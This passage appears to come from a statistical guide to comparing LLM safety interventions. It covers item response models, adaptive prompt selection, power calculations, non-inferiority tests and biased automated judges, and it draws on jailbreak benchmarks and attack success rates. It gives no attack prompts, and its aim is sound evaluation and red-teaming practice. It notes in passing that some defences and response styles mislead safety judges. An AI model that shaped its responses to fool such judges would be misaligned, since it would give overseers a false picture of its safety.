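The prior that Luettgau and colleagues use in HiBayES to compare two language models would be too narrow for a few dozen prompts. It allows the models' overall levels to vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 logits. They had thousands of results, which can outweigh such a prior. In the first example, where the standard error is 0.64 logits, the same prior would shrink an observed difference of 1 logit to roughly 0.05.

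The other choice is to treat two models as performing equivalently if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. In the first example, A's interval is about ±0.92 logits and B's is about ±0.84, so the interventions would count as equivalent, even though the interval for their difference is wide enough that one could have more than three times the other's odds of an unsafe response.

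### Choosing the most informative prompts

If a team has calibrated a large pool of prompts, it can use the information formula to choose which ones to run. In adaptive testing, a computer makes this choice during the test:

1. Start with a guess of the system's safety level.
2. Run the unused prompt with the most information at that level.
3. Judge the response and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the test reaches a set number of prompts.

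Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated the prompts on three quarters of their models and tested this procedure on the rest. On three of the eight benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen prompts predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% with 25 prompts. With 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage of adaptive selection lasted longer for a combined score over all eight, where it took about 55 random prompts to match 25 adaptive ones.

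Spagliardi and colleagues ran a similar test on six benchmarks, using the ranking of ten held-out models as the target. The table gives the rank correlation with the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Prompts used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
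| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | about 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The gain is large on some benchmarks and absent or negative on others. Part of the reason may be that SafetyBench had the most prompts but only 29 models for calibration and testing together. On AIR-Bench, random selection caught up with adaptive selection at around 50 prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that only a few AIR-Bench prompts discriminate sharply, so the adaptive test has little advantage left once it has used them, while larger random samples increasingly include the same prompts.

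The gains come from selecting prompts rather than from replacing averages with a model. When Spagliardi and colleagues applied the item response model to randomly chosen prompts, the rank correlation was between 0.06 lower and 0.01 higher than with plain averages. The test used the full benchmark's raw score as the target, which somewhat favours the averages.

Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that the model distinguishes systems whose raw scores are all close to 100%. On the Anthropic Red Team prompts, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% corresponded to safety levels almost five units apart. Much of that distance comes from the logit scale, which stretches differences near 100%. On 1,000 prompts, these scores mean 43 unsafe responses from one system and 1 from the other. A second unsafe response from the safer system would lower its log-odds of a safe response by 0.7, so its exact position on the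 scale is very uncertain.

Another drawback of adaptive selection when comparing two interventions is that each arm gets its own prompts, so the team loses the benefits of pairing and depends entirely on the calibrated difficulties. Giving both arms the same fixed set of prompts avoids this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed test of 25 prompts for how strictly models refuse. It predicted the corresponding full score with a typical error of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.062 for random prompts. If the errors for two arms were independent, the difference between their scores would have a typical error of 6.6 percentage points, which is small enough to rank very different models but too large to separate two similar interventions.

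Selecting the most informative prompts also changes the estimand. Models disagree on these prompts, so two interventions will usually differ more on them than on the whole pool. The team has to convert the result back to the original mix of prompts, and that conversion relies on the item response model being right about the prompts left out. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend item response methods for repeated or costly evaluations and advise running the full benchmark when an evaluation is small or happens only once. By that standard, most comparisons on a few dozen prompts do not need adaptive testing.

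### Whether safety is a single scale

Both the Rasch and the two-parameter model give each system one safety level, so they assume that a system that is safer on some prompts is also safer on the others, apart from chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption across their benchmarks, using the 134 systems with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the systems' safety levels, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

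The refusal strictness factor shows most clearly why one scale fails. Models that did well on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench, another test of refusing harmful requests (correlation 0.89). They tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful (correlations −0.67 and −0.77). Stricter models pass more of the harmful prompts but fail more of the harmless ones, and a positive discrimination parameter cannot describe a prompt on which stricter models do worse.

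Fitting harmful and harmless prompts together can therefore produce a meaningless safety level. In the earlier example, A responds unsafely to 10% of harmful requests and refuses 20% of harmless ones, while B has rates of 15% and 5%. On 30 prompts of each kind, A would pass 51 on average and B would pass 54. The Rasch model would rank B as safer, although B gives more unsafe responses. The two kinds of prompts need to be fitted separately.

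Truthfulness formed a second factor, almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The third factor, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call contextual harm, is based on AdvBench and the medical benchmark Health-ORSC. Only these two of the eight benchmarks used simple text matching to judge responses, so the factor may partly reflect the judging method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider at least two dimensions well established and the third less certain.

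In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) find more support for a single scale. In responses to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, the first factor was 7.4 times as strong as the second. They had decided to accept a single scale if this ratio exceeded 3. On a second set, XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, only just above that threshold.

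The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because MultiJail contains only harmful requests and doesn't test over-refusal or truthfulness. A single scale may be a fair approximation for a set of similar harmful prompts. However, the 61 systems in the MultiJail analysis were only 16 models run at different sampling settings, so they provide less independent evidence than 61 different models would. An intervention can also create differences that are rare between models. For example, a filter for weapons questions may greatly change the results in that category but not in others.

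### Prompts whose difficulty shifts with the intervention

In psychometrics, a question shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. In a safety comparison, this means a prompt's relative difficulty depends on the intervention. The prompt-by-intervention term in the mixed model also measures this dependence.

Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to languages. They split the difficulty of a prompt in a given language into three parts,

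difficulty = β + γ + τ,

where β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is how much harder the language is overall, and τ is the remaining shift for that prompt in that language. Their data came from 1.9 million responses, ten for each prompt and system. Averages had hidden large differences in both directions. Although earlier work had found models less safe in languages with little training data, 22 of the 61 systems were most vulnerable in English.

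The model can't separate γ from the τ values without further assumptions, because raising γ by one logit and lowering every τ by one logit gives the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the 40 prompts whose behaviour differed least between English and the other languages as anchors, with a tight prior to hold their τ values close to zero. A second prior pulled most of the other τ values towards zero but allowed a few large ones. Some of the largest came from severe translation errors, so inspecting the prompts with the most extreme values can also uncover mistakes in a test set.

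When comparing interventions, the choice of anchors can decide the result. In an earlier example, A failed on 60% of role-play prompts and 10% of coded ones, while B failed on 10% and 60%. If the team uses the role-play prompts as anchors, B comes out 2.6 logits safer, and the coded prompts appear to have shifted against it. If the team uses the coded prompts, A comes out 2.6 logits safer, and if it weights both kinds equally, the interventions come out equal. No statistical test can show which version is right, because all three describe the same data.

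Translation should leave a prompt's meaning unchanged, so a shift in the prompt's difficulty after translation can reasonably count as a flaw in the test. A safety intervention is meant to change how a model responds, and it may work on some prompts and not on others. The resulting shifts are part of the intervention's effect, so removing them would remove something the team wants to measure. A stratified comparison with weights chosen in advance keeps them in the estimate.

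Small data sets rarely reveal such shifts. In an earlier example, B had unsafe rates of 15% on easy prompts and 45% on hard ones. If the difficulties come from a reference model with rates of 10% and 60%, the Rasch model would predict 2.3 unsafe responses to 30 easy prompts under B, while the true expected number is 4.5. The gap is only about one standard deviation, so a check of the model's fit would usually miss it.

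Shifts in individual prompts are even harder to detect. Even with ten responses to a hard prompt under each intervention, the difference in log-odds has a standard error of about 0.9 logits, and among 60 prompts a few will show large differences by chance. A team can check two or three groups of prompts that it defined before the run, but it should treat any pattern it finds afterwards as an idea to test on new prompts.

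## How many prompts and responses are enough, and what a null result means

A comparison on 60 prompts can easily miss a real difference between two interventions. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true difference of a stated size. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. A team should calculate both before it collects any responses, because the comparison may not be worth running.

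### The sample-size formula

Suppose the true risk difference is δ and its estimate has a standard error *s*. A two-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result if the estimate is at least 1.96*s* from zero. The estimates follow a roughly normal curve centred on δ, and 80% of such a curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For 80% power, the significance threshold has to sit at that point:

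1.96*s* = δ − 0.84*s*, so δ = 2.80*s*.

In a paired design with *n* prompts and *m* responses to each prompt under each intervention,

*s*² = [Var(*b* − *a*) + (*W*(A) + *W*(B))/*m*] / *n*,

where, as before, Var(*b* − *a*) is the variation in the effect between prompts and *W*(A) and *W*(B) are the average response noise. Substituting this and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 7.85 × [Var(*b* − *a*) + (*W*(A) + *W*(B))/*m*] / δ².

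The factor 7.85 is the square of 2.80, apart from rounding. For 90% power it rises to 10.5, which means a third more prompts. Halving the difference to detect takes four times as many prompts. If the number of prompts is fixed, the same equation gives the minimum detectable difference:

δ = 2.80 × √([Var(*b* − *a*) + (*W*(A) + *W*(B))/*m*] / *n*).

Miller works through two examples with invented but plausible variances. In the first, he calculates that an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points between two models without response noise, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. In the second, the evaluation has 198 questions and the models' responses vary. Increasing the number of responses per question from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

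Both examples use a variance of 1/9, which, as noted earlier, should be 1/12 by Miller's formula. With 1/12, the first requirement falls to about 727 questions, and the detectable differences in the other example become 12.9 and 6.8 points. Either way, an evaluation with a few dozen prompts and one response to each can only detect large differences.

### Planning from a pilot

The paired data set with unsafe rates of 25% under A and 36.7% under B can serve as a pilot for a larger study. It had 13 discordant prompts out of 60, so the variance of a single prompt's difference is 13/60 − (7/60)² = 0.203. To detect a true difference of 11.7 points with 80% power, the team needs

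7.85 × 0.203 / 0.117² ≈ 117 prompts.

In a split design, the variance is the sum of the two arms' variances, 0.188 + 0.232 = 0.420, so the study requires about 242 prompts per arm. The paired study therefore takes 234 responses and the split study 484. McNemar's test requires slightly more, about 123 paired prompts, and the corresponding test for a split design requires about 245 prompts per arm. The exact version of McNemar's test requires somewhat more than 123.

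These figures assume that the true difference equals the pilot's estimate, but the pilot's 95% interval ran from 0.2 to 23.2 points. If the true difference is 5 points and the share of discordant prompts stays the same, a paired study needs about 670 prompts. A team does better to plan for the smallest difference that would change its decision, and to use the pilot only to estimate the variance.

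A team without a pilot study can guess the share of discordant prompts. The table gives the number of prompts needed for 80% power in a paired design with one response to each prompt under each intervention.

| Share of discordant prompts | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points | To detect 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 306 | 71 | – |
| 20% | 620 | 149 | 31 |
| 40% | 1,248 | 306 | 71 |

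The smallest numbers are optimistic, because the normal approximation is poor with so few discordant prompts.

### More responses or more prompts

Extra responses to the same prompts reduce response noise but not the variation in the effect between prompts. In the earlier example, where A does better on easy prompts (5% against 15%) and B does better on hard ones (60% against 45%), Var(*b* − *a*) is 0.016 and the response noise of the two arms totals 0.331. The table compares two ways of allocating the same number of responses when the claim is about a wider population of prompts.

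| Responses per intervention | Minimum detectable difference, 60 prompts | Minimum detectable difference, every response on a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 21.3 points | 21.3 points |
| 300 | 10.3 points | 9.5 points |
| 600 | 8.0 points | 6.7 points |
| 6,000 | 5.0 points | 2.1 points |

Sampling more responses to the same prompts is nearly as good as adding new prompts, up to about ten responses per prompt. After that, the returns fall quickly. Even with unlimited responses, an evaluation with 60 prompts could not reliably detect a difference below 4.5 points, and the true difference in this example is 2.5. Detecting a 2.5-point difference reliably would take about 4,360 prompts with one response each, 612 with ten, or 196 with an unlimited number.

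The best number of responses also depends on costs. Let *c* be the cost of writing and checking one new prompt, divided by the cost of collecting and judging one more response under each intervention. For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when

*m* = √( *c* × (*W*(A) + *W*(B)) / Var(*b* − *a*) ).

In the example, the best number of responses per prompt is about 5 if a new prompt costs the same as an extra pair of responses, and about 21 if it costs 20 times as much. If prompts are free, for instance because the team has a large pool of suitable ones, one response per prompt is best.

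If the claim is about only these 60 prompts, Var(*b* − *a*) drops out of the formula. The minimum detectable difference is then 6.6 points with ten responses per prompt and 2.1 points with a hundred.

### How much response noise to expect

Response noise tends to be the larger part of the uncertainty in most comparisons, so treating language models as deterministic functions is a serious mistake, which *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* says evaluators often make. The best evidence comes from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which estimates the noise for every pair of models on a benchmark, over 100,000 pairs in total. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from response noise. For two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on a set of software-engineering tasks, the standard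 error from the choice of questions was about one sixth of that from response noise. Averaging 36 responses per question would then cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one response.

That last case is the closest to two fine-tunes of one model. The table shows the combined effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models with about 50% accuracy.

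| Analysis | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one response | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged responses | 8 points |
| Paired, one response | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged responses | 2–4 points |

These are thresholds for a significant result. A true difference exactly at the threshold has only a 50% chance of producing a significant result, so for 80% power the true difference must be 43% larger than the threshold.

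The same data support a rule of thumb that, with one response per question, the standard error of a paired difference is roughly the ordinary standard error of one model's score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In the paired data set, this gives 5.6 points from A's rate and 6.2 from B's, close to the 5.9 points calculated from the individual prompts. The rule is useful for judging published comparisons that give only the two rates. But it is based entirely on benchmarks that test for correct answers, and on one of them the choice of questions became the larger source of noise at a low sampling temperature.

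*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) provides some direct evidence of how much responses to the same safety prompt vary. It tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model gave 20 responses to each request, five at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled them as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, the average across models was 11% or 18%, depending on which label included partial compliance.

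The share of prompts that change label is a poor measure of response noise because it grows with the number of responses. A prompt that draws an unsafe response only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. The figures for a fixed temperature are more useful. Over five runs, between 5% and 12% of the prompts changed label at temperature 0, and between 13% and 24% did at temperature 1. Instability was also concentrated in certain topics, affecting 89% of the requests for copyrighted text but none of the 15 on self-harm.

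Larsen also measures how often a single response to a prompt matches the majority label. For Llama 3.1 8B, it matches 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These rates are too favourable because the majority is taken over five responses that include the one being checked. With two labels, even labels chosen by coin toss would match the majority 69% of the time.

Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt on the basis of these results. That advice suits a team classifying individual prompts, but not one comparing unsafe rates. If a prompt draws unsafe responses 30% of the time, a majority vote will usually label it safe and hide most of its failures. One response is too few to classify a prompt reliably, but averaging single responses over many prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the unsafe rate.

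### Measuring reliability

The reliability of prompt-level scores, described earlier for baseline rates, equals the correlation across prompts between two independent runs, so it also measures how well repeat evaluations agree. A team can estimate both this reliability and the response noise from very little extra data.

The simplest way to estimate *W* is to run one intervention twice on the same prompts and halve the share of labels that change. This estimate is unbiased because a prompt with unsafe probability *p* changes label with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice its response noise. In the first example, easy prompts would change label 18% of the time and hard ones 48%, an average of 33%, so *W* is 0.165, as before. The reliability of a single response is 0.27.

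With several responses per prompt, the team can use split halves:

1. Randomly divide each prompt's responses into two equal halves.
2. Calculate each prompt's unsafe rate in each half.
3. Correlate the two sets of rates across prompts, and call the result *r*.
4. Calculate 2*r*/(1 + *r*), the reliability of all the responses together.

Charles Spearman and William Brown published the last formula in 1910. With ten responses per prompt in the first example, the halves would correlate at about 0.65, which gives the reliability of 0.79 mentioned earlier.

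High reliability does not guarantee a precise comparison, because it can come entirely from large differences in difficulty, which cancel out when both interventions run on the same prompts. The reliability of the differences between A and B is usually much lower. In the example where A does better on easy prompts and B on hard ones, that reliability is 0.32 with ten responses per prompt, so a list of the prompts on which B helps most would be mainly noise.

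Sample-size calculations also need Var(*b* − *a*), and the obvious estimate of it is too large. The observed differences between a prompt's two unsafe rates contain response noise, so the team has to subtract that noise:

Var(*b* − *a*) ≈ variance of the observed differences − (*W*(A) + *W*(B))/*m*.

With five responses per prompt in the same example, the observed variance would be about 0.082, five times the true value of 0.016. Adding prompts doesn't remove this error. In a test with five responses to each MATH500 question, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that the uncorrected estimate was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

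The variation within each prompt gives a much better estimate of *W* than the scatter of whole-run averages. If *c* of a prompt's *m* responses are unsafe, the estimate for that prompt is *c*(*m* − *c*)/(*m*(*m* − 1)), and the team averages these estimates over the prompts. With 100 prompts, five runs and an unsafe probability of 50%, the noise variance estimated from the five run averages has a typical error of 71%, compared with about 3% for the prompt-level estimate from the same data.

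Repeating the comparison on the same prompts tests only whether response noise could have changed the result. Splitting the prompts into random halves also accounts for which prompts the team happened to have. But two halves typically disagree by twice the standard error of the full comparison, or about 12 points in the paired data set, where each half has 30 prompts.

### Published comparisons are often too small

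Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the usual adversarial sets contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that several papers use subsets as small as 40, 50 or 100. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for the attack success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%.

Beyer and colleagues also reanalyse a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues, which claimed that OpenAI's o1 both resisted harmful requests better and refused fewer harmless ones than earlier models. On 250 prompts that test for over-refusal, o1 responded correctly to about 232 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 222, numbers that Beyer and colleagues read off a chart. Their test gives a p-value of 0.12, so they conclude that the public data alone do not support the claim, although Guan and colleagues' larger internal data sets do.

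This conclusion is too strong, because both models answered the same prompts and the test ignores the pairing. o1 failed on 18 prompts and Claude on 28, but the published totals don't show how many of these failures were on the same prompts. If both models failed on 13 or more of the same prompts, there were at most 20 discordant prompts (those only one model failed), and the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.041 or less. If they had no failures in common, the p-value would be well above 0.12.

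Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small sets. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of computations per prompt, so requiring large sets would exclude many academic researchers, and 50 prompts are enough to show that an attack works if its effect is very large. This is a fair argument for using small sets in early research on new attacks, but a much weaker one for using them to choose between two similar interventions, where the expected difference is small.

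Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, proposes a simple way to report whether a comparison was large enough. The resolution ratio is

*q* = *N* / *N**,

where *N* is the number of prompts used and *N** is the number needed to detect a difference as large as the observed one with 80% power. The comparison counts as resolved if *q* is at least 1. In the paired data set, *q* is 60/117, or 0.51.

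Kotawala calculated the ratio for 40 comparisons between five small open-weight models on four benchmarks, and 11 were unresolved. The 11 included all seven differences of 2 points or less and none of the 23 above 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 comparisons between neighbouring models in the top ten were unresolved, and 6 were unresolved after a correction for questions on related subjects. If benchmarks of this size can't reliably separate neighbouring models, there is little reason to trust a ranking of similar interventions on a few dozen prompts.

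The ratio contains no more information than the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. It equals the square of the test statistic divided by 2.80², so *q* ≥ 1 is the same as p ≤ 0.005. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives *q* = 0.49. Requiring *q* ≥ 1 is therefore a stricter significance threshold, in a form that benchmark designers may find easier to use. A value below 1 neither shows that the interventions are equal nor invalidates a significant result.

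### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

When power is low, most significant results are overestimates. Suppose the true difference is 5 points and the standard error is 5.9, as in the paired data set. The test then has only 14% power. An estimate must be at least 1.96 × 5.9 = 11.6 points from zero to be significant, so every significant estimate is more than twice the size of the true difference. Their average size is 14.5 points.

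The table repeats this calculation for other true differences, with the same standard error.

| True difference | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Significant estimates in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 14.0 points (7.0 times the truth) | 17% |
| 5 points | 14% | 14.5 points (2.9 times) | 2% |
| 11.7 points | 51% | 16.3 points (1.4 times) | under 0.1% |
| 16.5 points | 80% | 18.6 points (1.1 times) | under 0.1% |

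The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin recommended such calculations in 2014. They call an exaggerated estimate a type M (magnitude) error and an estimate in the wrong direction a type S (sign) error. The value used for the true difference has to come from outside the data, for example from earlier studies of similar interventions, because using the observed difference would assume that no exaggeration had occurred.

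The observed difference of 11.7 points in the paired data set only just passes the 11.6-point threshold. If interventions of this kind usually differ by about 5 points, 11.7 is probably a large overestimate, even though it is significant in the paired z-test. A team that tries many small changes and keeps those with significant improvements will see most of the improvements shrink in the next test for the same reason. Running the chosen intervention again on new prompts and reporting only the new result gives a fair estimate of the improvement.

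### When unsafe responses are rare

If a model gives no unsafe responses to 60 prompts after an intervention, its true unsafe rate may still be close to 5%. With an unsafe rate of *p*, the probability of 60 safe responses is (1 − *p*)^60. This falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so 4.9% is the upper 95% confidence limit. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts, known as the "rule of three", gives a good approximation. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 prompts without an unsafe response, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995.

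More responses per prompt help only with claims about the fixed set of prompts. If 60 prompts get 50 responses each and all 3,000 are safe, the average unsafe rate on those prompts is probably below 0.1%. But if 4% of the prompts in the wider population always drew an unsafe response, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them 9% of the time, no matter how many responses the team collected.

Comparing two interventions with rare failures is harder still. The exact McNemar test can't reach significance with fewer than six discordant prompts, since even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.0625. Suppose A never fails and B fails on 5% of prompts. On 60 prompts, the team should expect three discordant ones. It would need roughly 160 prompts for an 80% chance of getting at least six.

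Some popular prompt sets have this problem with almost any recent model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested eight models with up to 8 billion parameters on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. Without any attack or defence, six of the eight responded safely to between 94.8% and 100% of the requests. Two models scored 99.8%, which means one unsafe response in 520, so no intervention could improve their results by more than one prompt. Statisticians call this a floor effect, because the unsafe rate is so near zero that it has almost no room to fall.

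The same requests show differences between defences more clearly when they are harder to refuse. Wang and colleagues applied six types of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and the safe rates of those six models fell to between 35.4% and 86.5%. On Qwen3-8B, for example, the safe rate under jailbreaks then rose from 75.6% to 98.8% with a system prompt that describes the model as a safe assistant, and to 93.1% with one that describes safe responses as its task.

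Results on harder prompts don't show how the interventions handle plain requests. If plain requests are what matter, the right conclusion is that both interventions performed almost perfectly and the test could not detect a difference between them.

### Why a null result does not show equality

A non-significant result may be compatible with a large true difference. In the first example, the stratified estimate was zero, but its 95% interval ran from −21 to +21 points.

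After a null result, the confidence interval shows which differences the data have not ruled out. Some analysts instead calculate the test's power at the observed difference, but this adds no information because "observed power" is determined by the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower power.

To claim that two interventions are about equally safe, the team needs a margin, the largest difference it would regard as unimportant. An equivalence test checks whether the true difference is within that margin in either direction, while a non-inferiority test checks only that one intervention isn't worse by more than the margin. Safety teams usually need the non-inferiority test. For example, B may refuse far fewer harmless requests than A, and the team wants to adopt B if its unsafe rate is at most 5 points higher than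 A's.

Both tests can use a 90% confidence interval for B's unsafe rate minus A's, which extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction:

- B is non-inferior if the upper end of the interval is below +5 points.
- A and B are equivalent if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

The interval is 90% because each comparison with a limit is a one-sided test at the 5% level. Drug regulators usually require the 2.5% level for non-inferiority, which corresponds to a 95% interval.

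The table applies both tests to two invented paired comparisons with one response per prompt and intervention.

| | 60 prompts | 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe only under B | 4 | 18 |
| Unsafe only under A | 3 | 15 |
| B minus A | 1.7 points | 1.0 points |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Standard error | 4.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 90% interval | −5.6 to +8.9 | −2.1 to +4.1 |
| Non-inferior, 5-point margin | Not shown | Yes |
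| Equivalent, 5-point margin | Not shown | Yes |

Neither comparison found a significant difference, but only the larger one supports a claim that the interventions are about equally safe. The smaller one has the higher p-value, so a team that took high p-values as evidence of equality would wrongly find it more convincing. With so few discordant prompts, the team should use an interval designed for small paired samples, such as Bonett–Price or Tango, instead of the normal interval.

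Showing that two interventions are nearly equal often takes more data than finding a difference between them. If they are in fact identical, the number of prompts for 80% power is

- for non-inferiority: 6.18 × [Var(*b* − *a*) + (*W*(A) + *W*(B))/*m*] / margin²
- for equivalence: 8.56 × [Var(*b* − *a*) + (*W*(A) + *W*(B))/*m*] / margin²

In the first example, where both interventions have the same unsafe probability on every prompt, Var(*b* − *a*) is zero and the response noise adds up to 0.33. With one response per prompt and a 5-point margin, the team would need about 816 prompts for non-inferiority and 1,130 for equivalence. With ten responses per prompt, these fall to 82 and 113. Sixty prompts would be enough for non-inferiority with 14 responses each. Repeated responses help this much only because the interventions behave identically on every prompt. If the interventions differ on individual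 prompts but have the same average, the team needs more prompts.

The margin matters as much as the sample size, and the team has to set it before seeing the results. It should depend on the harm and on the current unsafe rate. A 5-point margin may be reasonable when A's unsafe rate is 35%, but if A's rate is 2%, the same margin would let B pass with a rate of almost 7%, more than three times as high.

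## Errors that adjusting for difficulty does not remove

The comparison can be wrong even if both arms face equally difficult prompts. The judge may mislabel one arm's responses more often than the other's, many of the prompts may be near-copies, or the provider may change the model between runs. Pairing, stratification and regression do not correct these errors, and collecting more data often makes a false result look more certain.

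### Judges that treat the arms differently

A judge's sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of safe responses it labels safe. Both can depend on how a response is written. Suppose intervention A makes a model answer bluntly, while intervention B makes it open with warnings and apologies even when it gives dangerous advice. The judge labels 90% of unsafe responses unsafe under A but only 60% under B, and it mislabels 5% of safe responses as unsafe under both.

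| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 20% | 20% |
| Unsafe and flagged | 0.9 × 20% = 18% | 0.6 × 20% = 12% |
| Safe but flagged | 0.05 × 80% = 4% | 0.05 × 80% = 4% |
| Measured unsafe rate | 22% | 16% |

The interventions are equally safe, but B appears safer by 6 points. This gap would be smaller than its standard error with 60 prompts per arm, but about six times its standard error with 3,000.

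A judge with the same error rates in both arms distorts the comparison less. It multiplies the true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so with arm A's error rates a 10-point difference would shrink to 8.5 points but keep its direction. When the error rates differ between arms, the ranking can reverse. For example, if B's true unsafe rate were 25%, its measured rate would be 18.75%, still below A's measured rate of 22%.

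Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that judges disagreed sharply about whether attacks succeeded. They tested eight classes of attack on three models with the same 50 requests, which gives 150 cases per class. For one class, keyword matching gave an attack success rate of 96.0%, a trained classifier gave 62.7%, and a language model with written scoring criteria gave 2.7%. That class ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third.

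Keyword matching counts a response as unsafe if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Of the 50 responses that Nguyen and colleagues inspected from one model, 31 only restated the request, without refusing or helping. The classifier did not always give attacks higher rates than the language model did. It gave another class of attack 0%, while the language model gave it 37.3%. Nobody validated the three judges against independent human labels, and when an attack produced several responses, the judges did not always score the same one. The results therefore show that the choice of judge can decide a ranking, but they do not show which judge was right.

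*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of 400 and 330 responses. The best judge, JADES, splits each harmful request into sub-questions and scores them separately. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the harmless responses. Each set came from researchers who also developed one of the six judges, so Mu gives more weight to results that hold on both.

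A judge's overall success rate can be close to correct even when many of its individual labels are wrong. The JailbreakBench judge, one of the two weakest judges, agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second set. The published figures imply that it flagged 85 of the 330 responses as successful attacks, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 that human annotators had identified. Its measured success rate of 25.8% was still close to the 22.1% from the human labels because the two kinds of error partly cancelled. An intervention that makes one kind of error more common would change how much they cancel.

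### Checking the judge in both arms

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides direct evidence that a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the responses. It covers 6,642 human-labelled responses from four models. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the same judge was right 45% of the time for one model's answers to unmodified requests and 58% for another's. These figures understate judges' accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged. That excluded nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

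The study did not test safety interventions, but it warns that they may make judges less accurate. For example, one well-known defence trains a model to respond to unsafe requests with incoherent text, which judges may misjudge.

Checking only flagged responses also fails to catch unsafe responses that the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged responses that people consider harmful. In the example, this would give 18% for A and 12% for B. The false 6-point gap would remain because it comes entirely from the missed responses. Adding judges doesn't replace human labels either, since the study found types of request on which several judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

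A team can test for style effects before the comparison. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) adds a safety-irrelevant feature to one model's responses and measures how far the judge's preferences shift. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that an apologetic opening alone shifted preferences by up to 98%. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports four judges' false negative and false positive rates for several styles. In the example, the team could add B's usual warnings to A's saved responses and see whether the labels change.

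Labels that agree closely with people's labels can still show a false difference between interventions. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no labels, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81, a level researchers often call "almost perfect". Significance tests on the raw labels still gave false positives about 37% of the time.

Arawjo also gives an example with real essays on four topics. Trained human raters found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47), but the average scores from six language-model judges differed significantly (p = 0.0002). After a correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

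### Correcting the measured rates

If the team knows the judge's error rates in an arm, it can recover the true unsafe rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this gives 20% for both A (0.17/0.85) and B (0.11/0.55). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The error rates come from a sample that both people and the judge have labelled.

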